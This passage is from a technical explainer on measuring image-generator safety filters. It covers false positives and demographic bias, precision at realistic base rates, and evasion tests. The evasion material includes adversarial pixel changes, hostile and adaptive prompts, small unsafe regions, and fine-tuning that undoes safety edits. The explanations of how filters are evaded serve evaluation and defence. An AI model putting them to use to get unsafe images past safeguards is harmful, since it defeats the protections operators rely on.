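| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 blocked harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling them apart in this test. Llama Guard 4 caught about three times as many harmful images when it also received the prompt, which suggests that an image's purpose is often unclear from the picture alone. These figures don't measure how well the filters detect nudity or gore, which is closer to what most of them were built for.

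The last row shows results for Zhu and colleagues' own method, which checks a list of conditions for each of five harmful uses. They wrote the benchmark's prompts around the same five uses, so the method may do less well on harmful pictures that others collect.

### Whom false positives affect

UnsafeBench counts a painted nude as unsafe, although Qu and colleagues call this an open question. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) counts all artistic nudity as safe. Letting a painted nude through is therefore an error in the first study and correct in the second.

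Riccio and colleagues obtained 143 contemporary artworks, by almost 80 artists, that social media platforms had censored. They ran three public classifiers on these artworks, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

| Share blocked | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
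| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble, blocked the least art, but it let through more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general, not better at recognising art. The classifiers probably blocked a larger share of the 143 artworks than they would of contemporary nudes overall, because platforms had already blocked every one of these works. All three classifiers blocked the same 5 works and passed the same 55, but they disagreed on the other 83.

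False positive rates also differ depending on who is pictured. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested the safety checker, LAION's CLIP-based classifier and NSFW-CNN, an older type of neural network. They used 11,106 web images from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and 11,628 everyday photographs from MSCOCO, all annotated with the perceived gender of the people shown. They treated every image as safe, so every blocked image counted as a false positive.

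| False positive rate | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The LAION classifier blocked pictures of women in GCC 28 times as often as pictures of men. Some of those web images may have been suggestive, so part of the gap may not be error. But the classifier also blocked pictures of women far more often in MSCOCO, and most of the blocked pictures that the team inspected showed women doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. The team's maps of which parts of a picture most influenced the classifier centred on faces, especially women's. The safety checker showed a small gender gap in GCC and almost none in MSCOCO.

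All three classifiers blocked images of people with lighter skin more often than images of people with darker skin. In GCC, the safety checker blocked 5.2% of images in the lighter-skinned group and 1.6% in the darker-skinned group, but the second figure is based on only about 17 blocked images out of 1,048. Leu and colleagues advise caution about this result.

The safety checker blocked 9.1% of GCC pictures of children under 15, compared with 6.8% for people aged 15 to 29 and 4.0% for those aged 30 to 64. These figures are from the paper's table, as its text assigns some of the age patterns to the wrong classifiers. Many of the blocked pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes. Leu and colleagues say the higher rate for children is unexplained, but the special care stage is a likely contributor for the safety checker.

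The safety checker also blocked sausages, bananas and doughnuts, which the other two classifiers let through. Leu and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe images the classifiers missed, partly because collecting such images raises ethical concerns, and they did not test generated images. An operator can run a similar audit on a generator by requesting the same everyday scenes with people from different groups and comparing how often the filter blocks each group.

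### From a test score to precision in use

Most test sets contain far more unsafe images than ordinary traffic does. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

$$F_1=\frac{2rb}{b(1+r)+f(1-b)}$$

On a balanced test set, where *b* is one half, this becomes 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*). The false positive rate then has little influence on the score. The table compares three filters, each with 90% recall.

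| False positive rate | F1, balanced test | Precision, balanced test | Precision, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 99% | 48% |
| 5% | 0.92 | 95% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 90% | 8% |

The best and worst of these filters differ by only 0.04 in F1, yet the best has almost six times the precision at a base rate of 1%.

A test set full of lookalikes has the opposite fault, making the false positive rate look worse than it would be in ordinary use. An operator can avoid both problems by measuring recall on a set with many unsafe images and the false positive rate on a random sample of safe output, then combining the two at a realistic base rate. Leu and colleagues' results on ordinary pictures allow a rough version of this calculation. If the safety checker caught 90% of unsafe images and 1% of images were unsafe, its precision would be about 42% at the MSCOCO false positive rate and 16%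 at the GCC rate. On the same assumptions, the LAION classifier's false positive rates on GCC would give a precision of about 58% for pictures of men and 5% for pictures of women.

The sample of safe images has to be large. Several filters in Zhu and colleagues' test blocked none of the 200 harmless images, but a filter with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still block none of them about one time in twenty. If 1% of images were unsafe, a false positive rate of 1.5% would give even the method with 90.8% recall a precision of only about 38%.

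The base rate is also hard to establish. The makers of LAION-400M, a dataset of web images, put its share of NSFW images below 1%. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, questioned that claim after searches for words such as "nun" repeatedly returned NSFW images, and they judged the dataset's CLIP-derived NSFW labels unreliable. An operator can't find the base rate by counting blocked images, either. In the earlier worked example, the filter blocked 585 images although there were only 100 unsafe ones.

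Precision in use is easier to measure directly, by having annotators label a random sample of the images that the filter blocks. A sample of 400 images is enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure this way, because the missed images are scattered among the safe ones that users receive. In the worked example, annotators would have to check about 940 of the images shown to users to find one that the filter should have blocked.

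## Testing a filter against deliberate evasion

A user who wants an unsafe image can keep trying until one passes the filter. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe image that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Anyone reporting an evasion test therefore has to state how many attempts were allowed.

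### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on an output filter succeeds when an image passes the filter and is also unsafe in the judgement of someone, or something, other than that filter. The *attack success rate* is the share of all attempts that meet both conditions:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{images that pass and are unsafe}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Studies don't always count this way, and the choice can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator generates one image from each of 1,000 hostile prompts. Human annotators judge 400 of the images unsafe. The filter blocks 280 of these and 20 harmless images, so 700 images pass, including 120 unsafe ones.

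| What the evaluator counts as a success | Images | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| The image passes | 700 | 70% |
| The image passes and annotators judge it unsafe | 120 | 12% |
| The image passes and a second classifier flags it | 60 | 6% |
| The image passes and the filter under test flags it | 0 | 0% |

The bottom row is zero for any filter because a filter blocks every image it flags. The 6% figure holds if a second classifier misses half of the 120 unsafe images and flags no harmless ones. The 70% includes 580 harmless images, which an attacker would count as failures.

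Hostile prompts often produce harmless pictures when people test generators. Leng and colleagues found that the Moderation API classified 99.4% of the damaged pictures from their unsafe prompts as safe. An evaluator who checked only whether pictures passed the filter would record nearly all of these as successful attacks.

How easy a filter appears to evade also depends on the generator. With all external filters switched off, the average unsafe share on one of Leng and colleagues' prompt sets was 20.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 61.3% for Janus Pro. A filter with the same recall on both would appear about three times as easy to evade on Janus Pro. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by also reporting the unsafe share without the filter, which is 40% in the invented test.

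Using a second classifier as the judge takes little effort, but the result depends heavily on which classifier is used. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports that the attack success rate for one set of prompts was 51.4% with NudeNet as the judge, 12.5% with Q16 and 1.5% with the safety checker. Q16's lower figure is unsurprising because it isn't meant to detect nudity. But NudeNet and the safety checker are both designed to detect sexual content, and their figures differ by a factor of 34.

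The classifier used to score the results can also be biased when it isn't the filter under test. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that uses a classifier's score to steer the generator towards safer pictures. That classifier would tend to rate the results too favourably, so the evaluation used a second one. The same concern applies to filters built on the same model. Q16, MultiHeaded, the LAION detector and the safety checker all rely on CLIP's image embeddings, so a picture that CLIP represents badly could get past all four.

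Human annotators are the best available judges, though they also make mistakes. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition to find unsafe outputs, in which five professional annotators rated each submission. The organisers mixed in items with known answers, and the annotators' average accuracy on image safety was 92%. Evaluators can reduce the work by having people check only the images that pass the filter, since a blocked image can't be a successful evasion.

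### Small unsafe regions

Some unsafe images pass even if nobody has tried to disguise them, because the safety checker reduces the whole image to a single embedding. When only a small part of the image is unsafe, the rest can pull the score below the threshold.

In this invented example, the threshold is 0.20. The unsafe region would score 0.28 on its own, and the background would score 0.12. Treat both embeddings as having length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, and suppose that the embedding of the whole picture is a mixture with a weight of 0.2 on the region and 0.8 on the background. Its score is then:

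$$\frac{0.2\times0.28+0.8\times0.12}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.8^2+2\times0.2\times0.8\times0.5}}=\frac{0.152}{0.917}\approx0.17$$

The filter would block the region if it were shown alone, but it allows the whole image. With these numbers, the region would need a weight of about 0.35 for the whole image to reach the threshold.

CLIP doesn't really average the parts of a picture in this way, and a small but striking detail can have influence out of proportion to its area. But the pattern fits what researchers have seen. Rando and colleagues noticed that the safety checker missed sexual content in crowded scenes. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) reports that the checker tended to miss unsafe images with complex content, and that NudeNet often missed small body parts.

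An operator could lower the threshold to 0.16, but the filter would then also block every safe image that scores between 0.16 and 0.20. The operator could instead have the filter score regions of the picture separately and block the picture if any region exceeds the threshold. In the example, the region that scores 0.28 would exceed the threshold of 0.20, so the filter would block the picture.

Each additional check is also another chance to block a safe picture. Suppose the program checks the whole image and nine regions, and each of the ten checks wrongly flags 1% of safe images. If the errors are independent, the false positive rate becomes:

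$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}\approx9.6\%$$

If an image is blocked when any of ten checks flags it, and each check wrongly flags 1% of safe images, the combined false positive rate is about 9.6% if their errors are independent. If all ten wrongly flag the same images, the rate stays at 1%, so the true figure is probably between the two. If the filter catches 90% of unsafe images and 1% of all images are unsafe, a rise from 1% to 9.6% would cut the share of flagged images that are actually unsafe from about 48% to about 9%.

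To keep the total near 1% in the worst case, the operator would have to cut each check's false positive rate to about 0.1% by raising the threshold for regions. The filter may still catch unsafe regions at that threshold. The one in the example scores 0.28, so the threshold could rise well above 0.20 without missing it, but scores for real regions will vary more. Cropping can also remove context, such as the beach around bare skin or the labels on a diagram of the body. A crop boundary can cut an unsafe region in two, and adding overlapping crops to prevent this increases the number of checks again. The operator can only find out whether checking regions is worthwhile by running both versions of the filter on the same unsafe images and the same random sample of safe output.

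### Altered images

To measure *robust accuracy*, an evaluator starts with images that the filter has classified correctly, alters each one within a set limit and runs the filter again:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{\text{altered images still classified correctly}}{\text{images classified correctly before alteration}}$$

Robust accuracy counts only the images that the filter classified correctly before they were altered. A filter that blocks everything would have a robust accuracy of 1, because no alteration could change its verdict. Multiplying robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, a filter that classifies 60% of images correctly and keeps 90% of those verdicts after alteration scores 54%, compared with 63% for a filter that classifies 90% correctly and keeps only 70% of those verdicts.

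Qu and colleagues measured robust accuracy for seven of the filters in UnsafeBench. For each filter, they drew three random samples of 500 correctly classified images, separately for web images and generated ones. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which people would hardly notice. They first added random noise, then used three established methods to search for changes that would make the filter misclassify the image. These methods require access to the filter's parameters, so they could not test GPT-4V.

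The table shows the results for generated images. The right-hand column leaves out the noise test and is calculated from the published figures.

| Filter | Random noise | Method A | Method B | Method C | Published average | Average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 0.999 | 0.353 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.355 | 0.141 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.290 | 0.054 |
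| Q16 | 0.999 | 0.313 | 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.999 | 0.474 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.408 | 0.211 |
| LAION detector | 0.999 | 0.451 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.444 | 0.259 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.999 | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.324 | 0.634 | 0.512 |
| LLaVA | 0.959 | 0.648 | 0.587 | 0.469 | 0.666 | 0.568 |

The safety checker kept 99.9% of its correct verdicts under random noise, but only 35.3%, 0% and 6.9% under the three deliberate methods. Its published average of 35.5% includes the noise result, which is not an attack. Without it, the average is 14.1%. Even that overstates how robust the filter is against an attacker who has the filter and can try every method on each image. Such an attacker needs only one method to succeed, so the filter can be expected to keep at most the lowest of the three results, which is 0% for the safety checker.

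Good results under noise, resizing or compression are weak evidence that a filter will resist an attacker. Random changes largely cancel out across an image's many thousands of pixel values, while deliberate ones can all push the filter's score in the same direction. *RAID* (2025) describes the same gap in detectors of AI-generated images, which researchers usually test against ordinary processing but which remain highly vulnerable to deliberate changes.

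Images near the threshold are the easiest to push across it. Qu and colleagues found that the images whose verdicts changed generally had lower confidence scores initially, and that the filters tended to be less confident about generated images. This may be why every filter except InstructBLIP had a lower average on generated images than on web images. The safety checker averaged 0.217 on web images across the three deliberate methods.

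Qu and colleagues credit large pre-trained models with making filters more robust, since NudeNet, the one filter trained from scratch, did worst. The advantage looks small for the four filters based on CLIP, which kept almost nothing under method B. LLaVA also takes its image features from CLIP and did much better, so something other than CLIP must account for the difference. The test itself may be the reason, because LLaVA and InstructBLIP answer in words and the team had to adapt the three methods to them. If the adapted versions are less effective, these two models would look more robust than they are.

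The figures also combine two kinds of error. The samples contained both safe and unsafe images, so a changed verdict could mean that the filter passed an unsafe image or blocked a harmless one. Only the first error helps someone evade the filter, so an operator can get a more useful figure by reporting results for safe and unsafe images separately.

#### Whether fine-tuning made LLaVA robust

Qu and colleagues then trained LLaVA further on four fifths of UnsafeBench and tested it on images from the remaining fifth, where its average robust accuracy was 0.952. The original model scored 0.666 on generated images and 0.725 on web images. The test set contained both kinds, so the fair baseline lies between those two figures, and the improvement is still large. On a separate set of generated images, the fine-tuned model averaged 0.912.

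These averages also include results for random noise. For the three deliberate methods alone, the averages are slightly lower, at 0.941 and 0.894. On the UnsafeBench images, the lowest result for any one method was 0.926. If the team used the same 500 images for every method, between 82% and 93% of the correct verdicts would have stayed correct under all three.

A stronger attack could only lower these figures, because any image that has already fooled the model would still count as a failure. The test used at most 100 steps per image and the same small limit on pixel changes. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that another vision-language filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, wrongly flagged many benign images under limits roughly three and six times as large.

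The training that Qu and colleagues describe added new examples and balanced the two classes, but it didn't include deliberately altered images. The fine-tuned model may have become more stable, or it may have become harder for these particular methods to search. A test designed for the fine-tuned model would help to tell these explanations apart. Until someone runs one, the 0.952 result supports the claim that fine-tuning helped under equal conditions, but an operator shouldn't assume that 95% of verdicts would survive a determined attacker.

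#### Who could alter an image before the check

Only the noise column is relevant to an ordinary user, as a rough indication of whether small accidental changes affect the filter's result. The three deliberate methods simulate a user who has white-box access to the filter and can change the picture before the filter checks it.

A user of a hosted generator usually can't alter an image before the filter checks it, even if they know the filter's parameters. The image goes straight from the generator to the filter on the company's servers, and the user influences it only through the prompt and any uploaded picture. Someone who runs the whole system can alter the image but doesn't need to, since they can remove the filter.

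The altered-image test is therefore most relevant to services that check pictures supplied by users, such as editing tools that accept uploads or websites where people post images. Filters with public parameters are the most vulnerable. Keeping the parameters private helps, but images altered to fool one model can also fool others. The altered images in *RAID* transferred well across seven detectors.

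### Hostile prompts

Users of a hosted generator can mostly change only the prompt, so tests with hostile prompts are closer to their situation. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed defence studies, presents a system of the same name that checks the prompt instead of the finished image. The generator's own text encoder produces an embedding at the end of the prompt that summarises the prompt's meaning, and SafeGuider passes this embedding to a small trained classifier. If the classifier labels the prompt unsafe, SafeGuider removes words until the rest scores as safe, keeping as much of the harmless meaning as possible, so the user receives a picture instead of a refusal.

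The team compared SafeGuider with other filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how many sexual prompts got past each filter and how many harmless captions each one blocked. The sexual prompts come from I2P, an existing collection of prompts from online communities. The safety checker is the only filter in the table that examines the image.

| Filter | Hostile prompts that passed | Harmless captions blocked |
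|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 1.0% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0% | 1.25% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| Safety checker | 40.3% | 0.6% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 47.7% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.15% |

The three commercial text services rarely blocked harmless captions but let most hostile prompts through. GuardT2I and the NSFW Text Classifier stopped about three quarters of the hostile prompts but also blocked a third to a half of the harmless ones. SafeGuider did well on both measures, though its false positive rate was higher, at 0.70%, on a second set of harmless captions. If 1% of prompts were hostile and SafeGuider caught 94.5% of them, about 86% of the prompts it blocked would be hostile at the lower false positive rate, and about 58% at the higher one.

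However, Qi and colleagues count every hostile prompt that passes one of these filters as a successful attack, even if the resulting image is safe. When they ran the same sexual prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 without SafeGuider, the rate of unsafe generation was about 60%. If the rate is similar on version 1.4 and among the prompts that pass the filter, the attack success rate against OpenAI Moderation would be about 55%, not 91%.

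This way of counting especially understates the performance of the safety checker, which should let a harmless picture through even if the prompt was hostile. On I2P, 40.3% of attempts passed, but the checker removed 81.0% of the nudity, as measured by NudeNet. A lower pass rate doesn't always mean that less nudity remains. On another set of prompts, only 7.4% of attempts passed, but 26.6% of the nudity remained, compared with 19.0% on I2P.

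The checker's results on non-sexual prompts are harder to believe. All 17 of its concepts are sexual, yet it reportedly stopped 79% of the non-sexual prompts in I2P while removing only 15.8% of the content that Q16 judged harmful. Qi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. An operator should not take the 79% as evidence that the checker detects violence or hate.

#### When the attacker knows the defence

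The I2P prompts predate SafeGuider, so they represent a user who tries prompts that worked for other people, not one who studies this filter. Qi and colleagues therefore also ran an *adaptive* test, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of both the generator and SafeGuider, which makes this a white-box test.

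For this test, they counted attack success properly, multiplying the share of prompts that passed by the share of those prompts that produced an unsafe image. When the attack aimed only at getting past the filter, 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced an unsafe image:

$$0.0734\times0.1333\approx0.98\%$$

Counting only the prompts that passed the filter would have made the attack look more than seven times as successful. The attack's highest success rate in any version of the test was 1.84%, when it balanced evading the filter against keeping the picture unsafe. Without SafeGuider, the same collection of prompts succeeded 87.22% of the time.

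Qi and colleagues attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, which are to get past the filter and to produce an unsafe picture. SafeGuider checks an embedding that the generator also uses, so changing a prompt enough to make it look safe tends to make the picture safe too. An output filter with its own image encoder has less of this protection. In the altered-image test, tiny changes reversed the filter's decision, though the picture looked the same to a person.

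The 1.84% figure is still uncertain. Many of the percentages for this collection fit a total of 218 prompts. If that is the total, 1.84% is four successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.6%. The test used only NudeNet to identify unsafe images, so any it missed would raise the figure. The test also covered only sexual content and a limited range of strategies, and another attacker might find a better one. A black-box user knows less than the attacker in this test, but may make many more attempts.

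A filter that does well on several existing prompt collections may still do poorly on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters that check text for language models, using 1,445 prompts. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones. These figures imply that only about 145 of the prompts were new, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

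Young suspects that the filters' training data included the public prompts. These were text filters, and an image filter's performance might not drop as much. The risk is similar, though, because researchers repeatedly use the same few prompt collections to develop and compare safeguards for image generators. An operator will get a more trustworthy result by writing new test prompts and keeping them private.

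### Attackers who see only the results

People can find unsafe outputs without knowing a model's internals. In a competition Quaye and colleagues organised, participants wrote prompts, looked at up to 12 pictures from several generators and submitted those they considered harmful. The organisers compared annotators' verdicts on about 1,500 submissions with those of seven image and five text safety classifiers, all proprietary.

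| | Image classifiers: unsafe | Image classifiers: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: unsafe | 60.6% | 9.9% |
| Annotators: safe | 3.7% | 25.7% |

The 9.9% is a share of all submissions. Dividing the 60.6% that the classifiers caught by the 70.5% that annotators considered unsafe gives a recall of about 86%. The false positive rate was about 13%, but it would be much lower on ordinary pictures, because a participant had found each of the safe images in this set harmful.

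The text classifiers did far worse, catching only about 31% of the prompts that annotators judged unsafe. The competition rewarded prompts that looked harmless, which made it a particularly hard test for text classifiers, but a user trying to get past a prompt check would write the same kind of prompt. On these submissions, checking the finished picture caught many cases that checking the prompt alone would have missed.

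However, the 86% recall doesn't measure how well the image classifiers resist attack, because participants earned points when human annotators rated the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and gained nothing extra if a classifier missed the image. An attacker who knew which images had passed the classifiers could keep working on those. One participant also supplied about 37% of all submissions, so the result depends heavily on one person's approach.

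More recent research does target output filters directly. *Mirage* (2026) reports evading several output filters, with higher success rates than earlier attacks. Replacing one filter with another may therefore not solve the problem. Operators should test the whole service as a user would encounter it, with new prompts, a fixed number of attempts and human judges for the images that pass.

The number of attempts in such a test limits what it can prove. If an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

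Hosted services can reduce this risk without improving the filter by limiting how often a user tries. In the earlier example with a 2% success rate, suspending an account after 10 attempts instead of 50 would cut the chance of at least one success from 64% to about 18%. The benefit disappears if the user can easily open another account.

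## What a filter can do when the user controls the model

Limiting a user's attempts works only when a company runs the generator on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has no account to suspend and can choose whether to run an output filter. The filter is a separate program, and the generator doesn't need it to produce a picture. The surrounding software passes the finished picture to the filter and acts on the result. Most checks that run partway through generation are also separate from the generator, so the user can choose whether to run them too.

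### Three changes an operator can make

An operator can leave the filter out. Users then see everything the generator produces, regardless of the filter's recall in published tests.

An operator can also keep the filter but change its parameters, such as its thresholds or stored concepts, which can make it stricter or weaker. A company that weakens the filter could still say truthfully that its product includes the safety checker, but test results for the original would no longer apply. A customer can look for such changes by running a fixed set of images with known verdicts through the product. An auditor with access to the files can compare the filter's *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole file, with that of the published version. A match shows that the file is intact, but not that the software acts on the filter's verdicts.

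A user can weaken a filter without changing it by *fine-tuning* the generator, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of images, usually to teach it a new style or subject. The fine-tuned model then produces images unlike those the developers tested the filter on.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, provide some evidence of this. They edited the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress unsafe content, then used three methods to fine-tune the edited model on 1,220 images in the style of the manga series Naruto. They generated pictures with each version from the same 50 unsafe prompts. Annotators judged the pictures, except those that Stable Diffusion's own filter had blacked out.

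| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited for safety | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned (method A) | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned (method B) | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned (method C) | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

After every kind of fine-tuning, the number of unsafe pictures rose and the filter blocked fewer pictures. The rise suggests that the safety edit wore off, but some of the additional unsafe pictures may be ones the filter would previously have caught. Unsafe and blocked pictures together numbered 9 before fine-tuning and 8, 15 and 5 after methods A, B and C, so only method B increased the total. With methods A and C, the clearest change was that the filter stopped blocking anything.

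He et al. conclude that the filter failed to trigger where it should have. The new drawing style is a plausible cause, since Qu et al. found that filters often miss unsafe scenes in an artistic style. But nobody checked whether the blocked pictures were unsafe, so some may have been harmless. The fall from 7 blocked pictures to none is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 50 prompts, the rise from 2 unsafe pictures to 5 could easily be. An operator who fine-tunes a model still has good reason to retest the filter on the model's new output.

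### Choosing the training images

Without a filter, what the generator can draw depends on what it has learned. In their 2022 audit, Rando and colleagues expected careful selection of training images to be much more effective than any output filter, because safety is easier to design into a system than to add later.

The experiment by Friedrich and colleagues is a rough test of that expectation. Removing the unsafe 1.2% of the training images cut unsafe output by only about a fifth. An output filter that caught one unsafe picture in five would have done about as well, and most filters in earlier tests caught a larger share of the content they were built for. Cleaner training data still helps, though, after someone removes the filter.

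Selection can't stop a generator from combining harmless parts into a harmful picture, as *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) also notes. But the overall figure covers many kinds of content, so selection may work better for subjects that are harder to assemble from ordinary parts.

Developers also struggle to clean very large datasets thoroughly. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text from the web. Its makers had already used automated classifiers to discard sexual and other toxic material. Hong and colleagues still found many images from sexually explicit websites, even after a second filter had kept only images that closely matched their text.

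That second filter used CLIP to judge quality, not safety, and it discarded material associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Hong and colleagues did not measure whether the safety classifiers had a similar effect, but they warn that it is possible. If so, the harm would be harder to notice than a false positive from an output filter, because users can see that a picture is missing but not that the generator was trained on few pictures of people like them.

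Mistakes in the training data are also hard to correct. A developer can replace an output filter in an afternoon, but retraining a generator from scratch takes a lot of computing power, and *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) notes that unsafe concepts often persist even after retraining.

### Building safety into the weights

Developers can instead adjust a model after its main training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text network to convert the prompt into an embedding, the numbers that guide the picture. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023), an early example of this approach, fine-tuned CLIP so that an unsafe sentence would get nearly the same embedding as a harmless version of it.

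Call the original text network *T*₀ and the fine-tuned one *T*. If *t* is an unsafe sentence and *c*(*t*) is the same sentence without its unsafe content, the aim is:

$$T(t)\approx T(c(t))\approx T_0(c(t))$$

The first part makes the new network ignore the unsafe content. The second keeps harmless sentences close to their original positions, so Stable Diffusion can use the new network without being retrained. Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network for the same purpose.

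They built a training dataset, ViSU, from 165,000 groups of four items: a harmless caption, its picture, and an unsafe counterpart of each. They generated the unsafe items automatically, covering 20 categories that range from nudity and violence to theft. Two of the training objectives pull unsafe texts and images towards their harmless counterparts. Two more keep the harmless ones in place, because the first two alone would damage CLIP's handling of ordinary material.

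Poppi and colleagues report significantly less unsafe output. A user who makes an unsafe request also receives a harmless picture instead of a black square. Safe-CLIP's image network would be a poor basis for an output filter, because it was trained to ignore the unsafe content that a filter must detect. The text network is separate from the generator, which keeps everything it learned in its own weights, so the protection lasts only while the operator uses the safer text network.

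Other methods edit the generator itself. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which He and colleagues used in their experiment, changes the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. This leaves the user no separate safety component to remove, and the main risk is that further training will undo the edit.

### Whether the changes survive further training

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They applied each method, fine-tuned the resulting model on harmless images and checked whether harmful prompts then produced more unsafe pictures. The test simulates what happens when a business adapts a model for its customers without meaning to weaken its safeguards.

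The team fine-tuned the models separately on about 5,000 ordinary photographs with English captions, on similar sets with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, and on artistic and medical images. They used NudeNet and LlavaGuard together to classify the results as safe or unsafe. On 250 pictures that people had also labelled, the two classifiers together missed 11% of the unsafe ones and flagged 10% of the safe ones.

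The table shows seven of the methods. The first column of figures gives safety before fine-tuning, where 1 means no unsafe output. The other columns show how well safety held up after fine-tuning, and higher is better.

| Method | Safety before | After ordinary photographs | After non-English captions | After art and medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
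| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 |

The last three columns are best read as rankings, because the scores can't be converted into numbers of unsafe pictures. Under the paper's formula, a model whose safety did not change should score 0.5. SalUn produced almost no unsafe pictures to begin with, so it had little room to improve and could not score much above 0.55 on the same prompts, yet the table gives it 0.726.

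Even as rankings, the results show that a safety test at release is a poor guide to later safety. SalUn, MACE and STEREO were safer than RECE and UCE at first, but held up less well after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. AdvUnlearn, which was trained to withstand hostile prompts, ranked near the bottom in every test, so resistance to such prompts is evidently a different property from resistance to further training.

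A business that runs only the usual checks on a newly adapted model might not notice the loss of safety. After fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, image quality improved for all 11 methods, and none of the models followed prompts less closely. Alam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation. This preserved safety better than full fine-tuning for six methods and worse for four, so models adapted this way still need to be tested again.

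Scores also depend on the test prompts. After the models were fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, ESD scored 0.684 on ViSU's harmful prompts but 0.020 on a collection of prompts designed to get around safeguards. RECE scored 0.980 and 0.727 on the same two sets.

These findings also apply to newer generators. Alam et al. tested UCE and ESD on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, and UCE again held up better on both. He et al. applied UCE to FLUX.1-schnell, an earlier generator from Black Forest Labs. People judged 11 of 50 pictures from the original model unsafe, compared with 3 after the edit and 7 after subsequent fine-tuning. The numbers are small, but the filter blocked none of these pictures, so it can't explain the increase from 3 to 7.

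These losses were all accidental. Someone who wants to restore the unsafe content can train the model on images chosen for that purpose, and Alam and colleagues cite earlier work in which this succeeded. Safety built into the weights takes more skill and effort to remove than an output filter, but it can still be removed.

### Licences and hosting services

A licence can require filters or manual review even when the software doesn't enforce them, as Black Forest Labs' licence for FLUX.2 [dev] does. The company can use this requirement to act against a business that openly offers an unfiltered service, but it is hard to enforce against anonymous people using private computers, because the company can't see what they generate.

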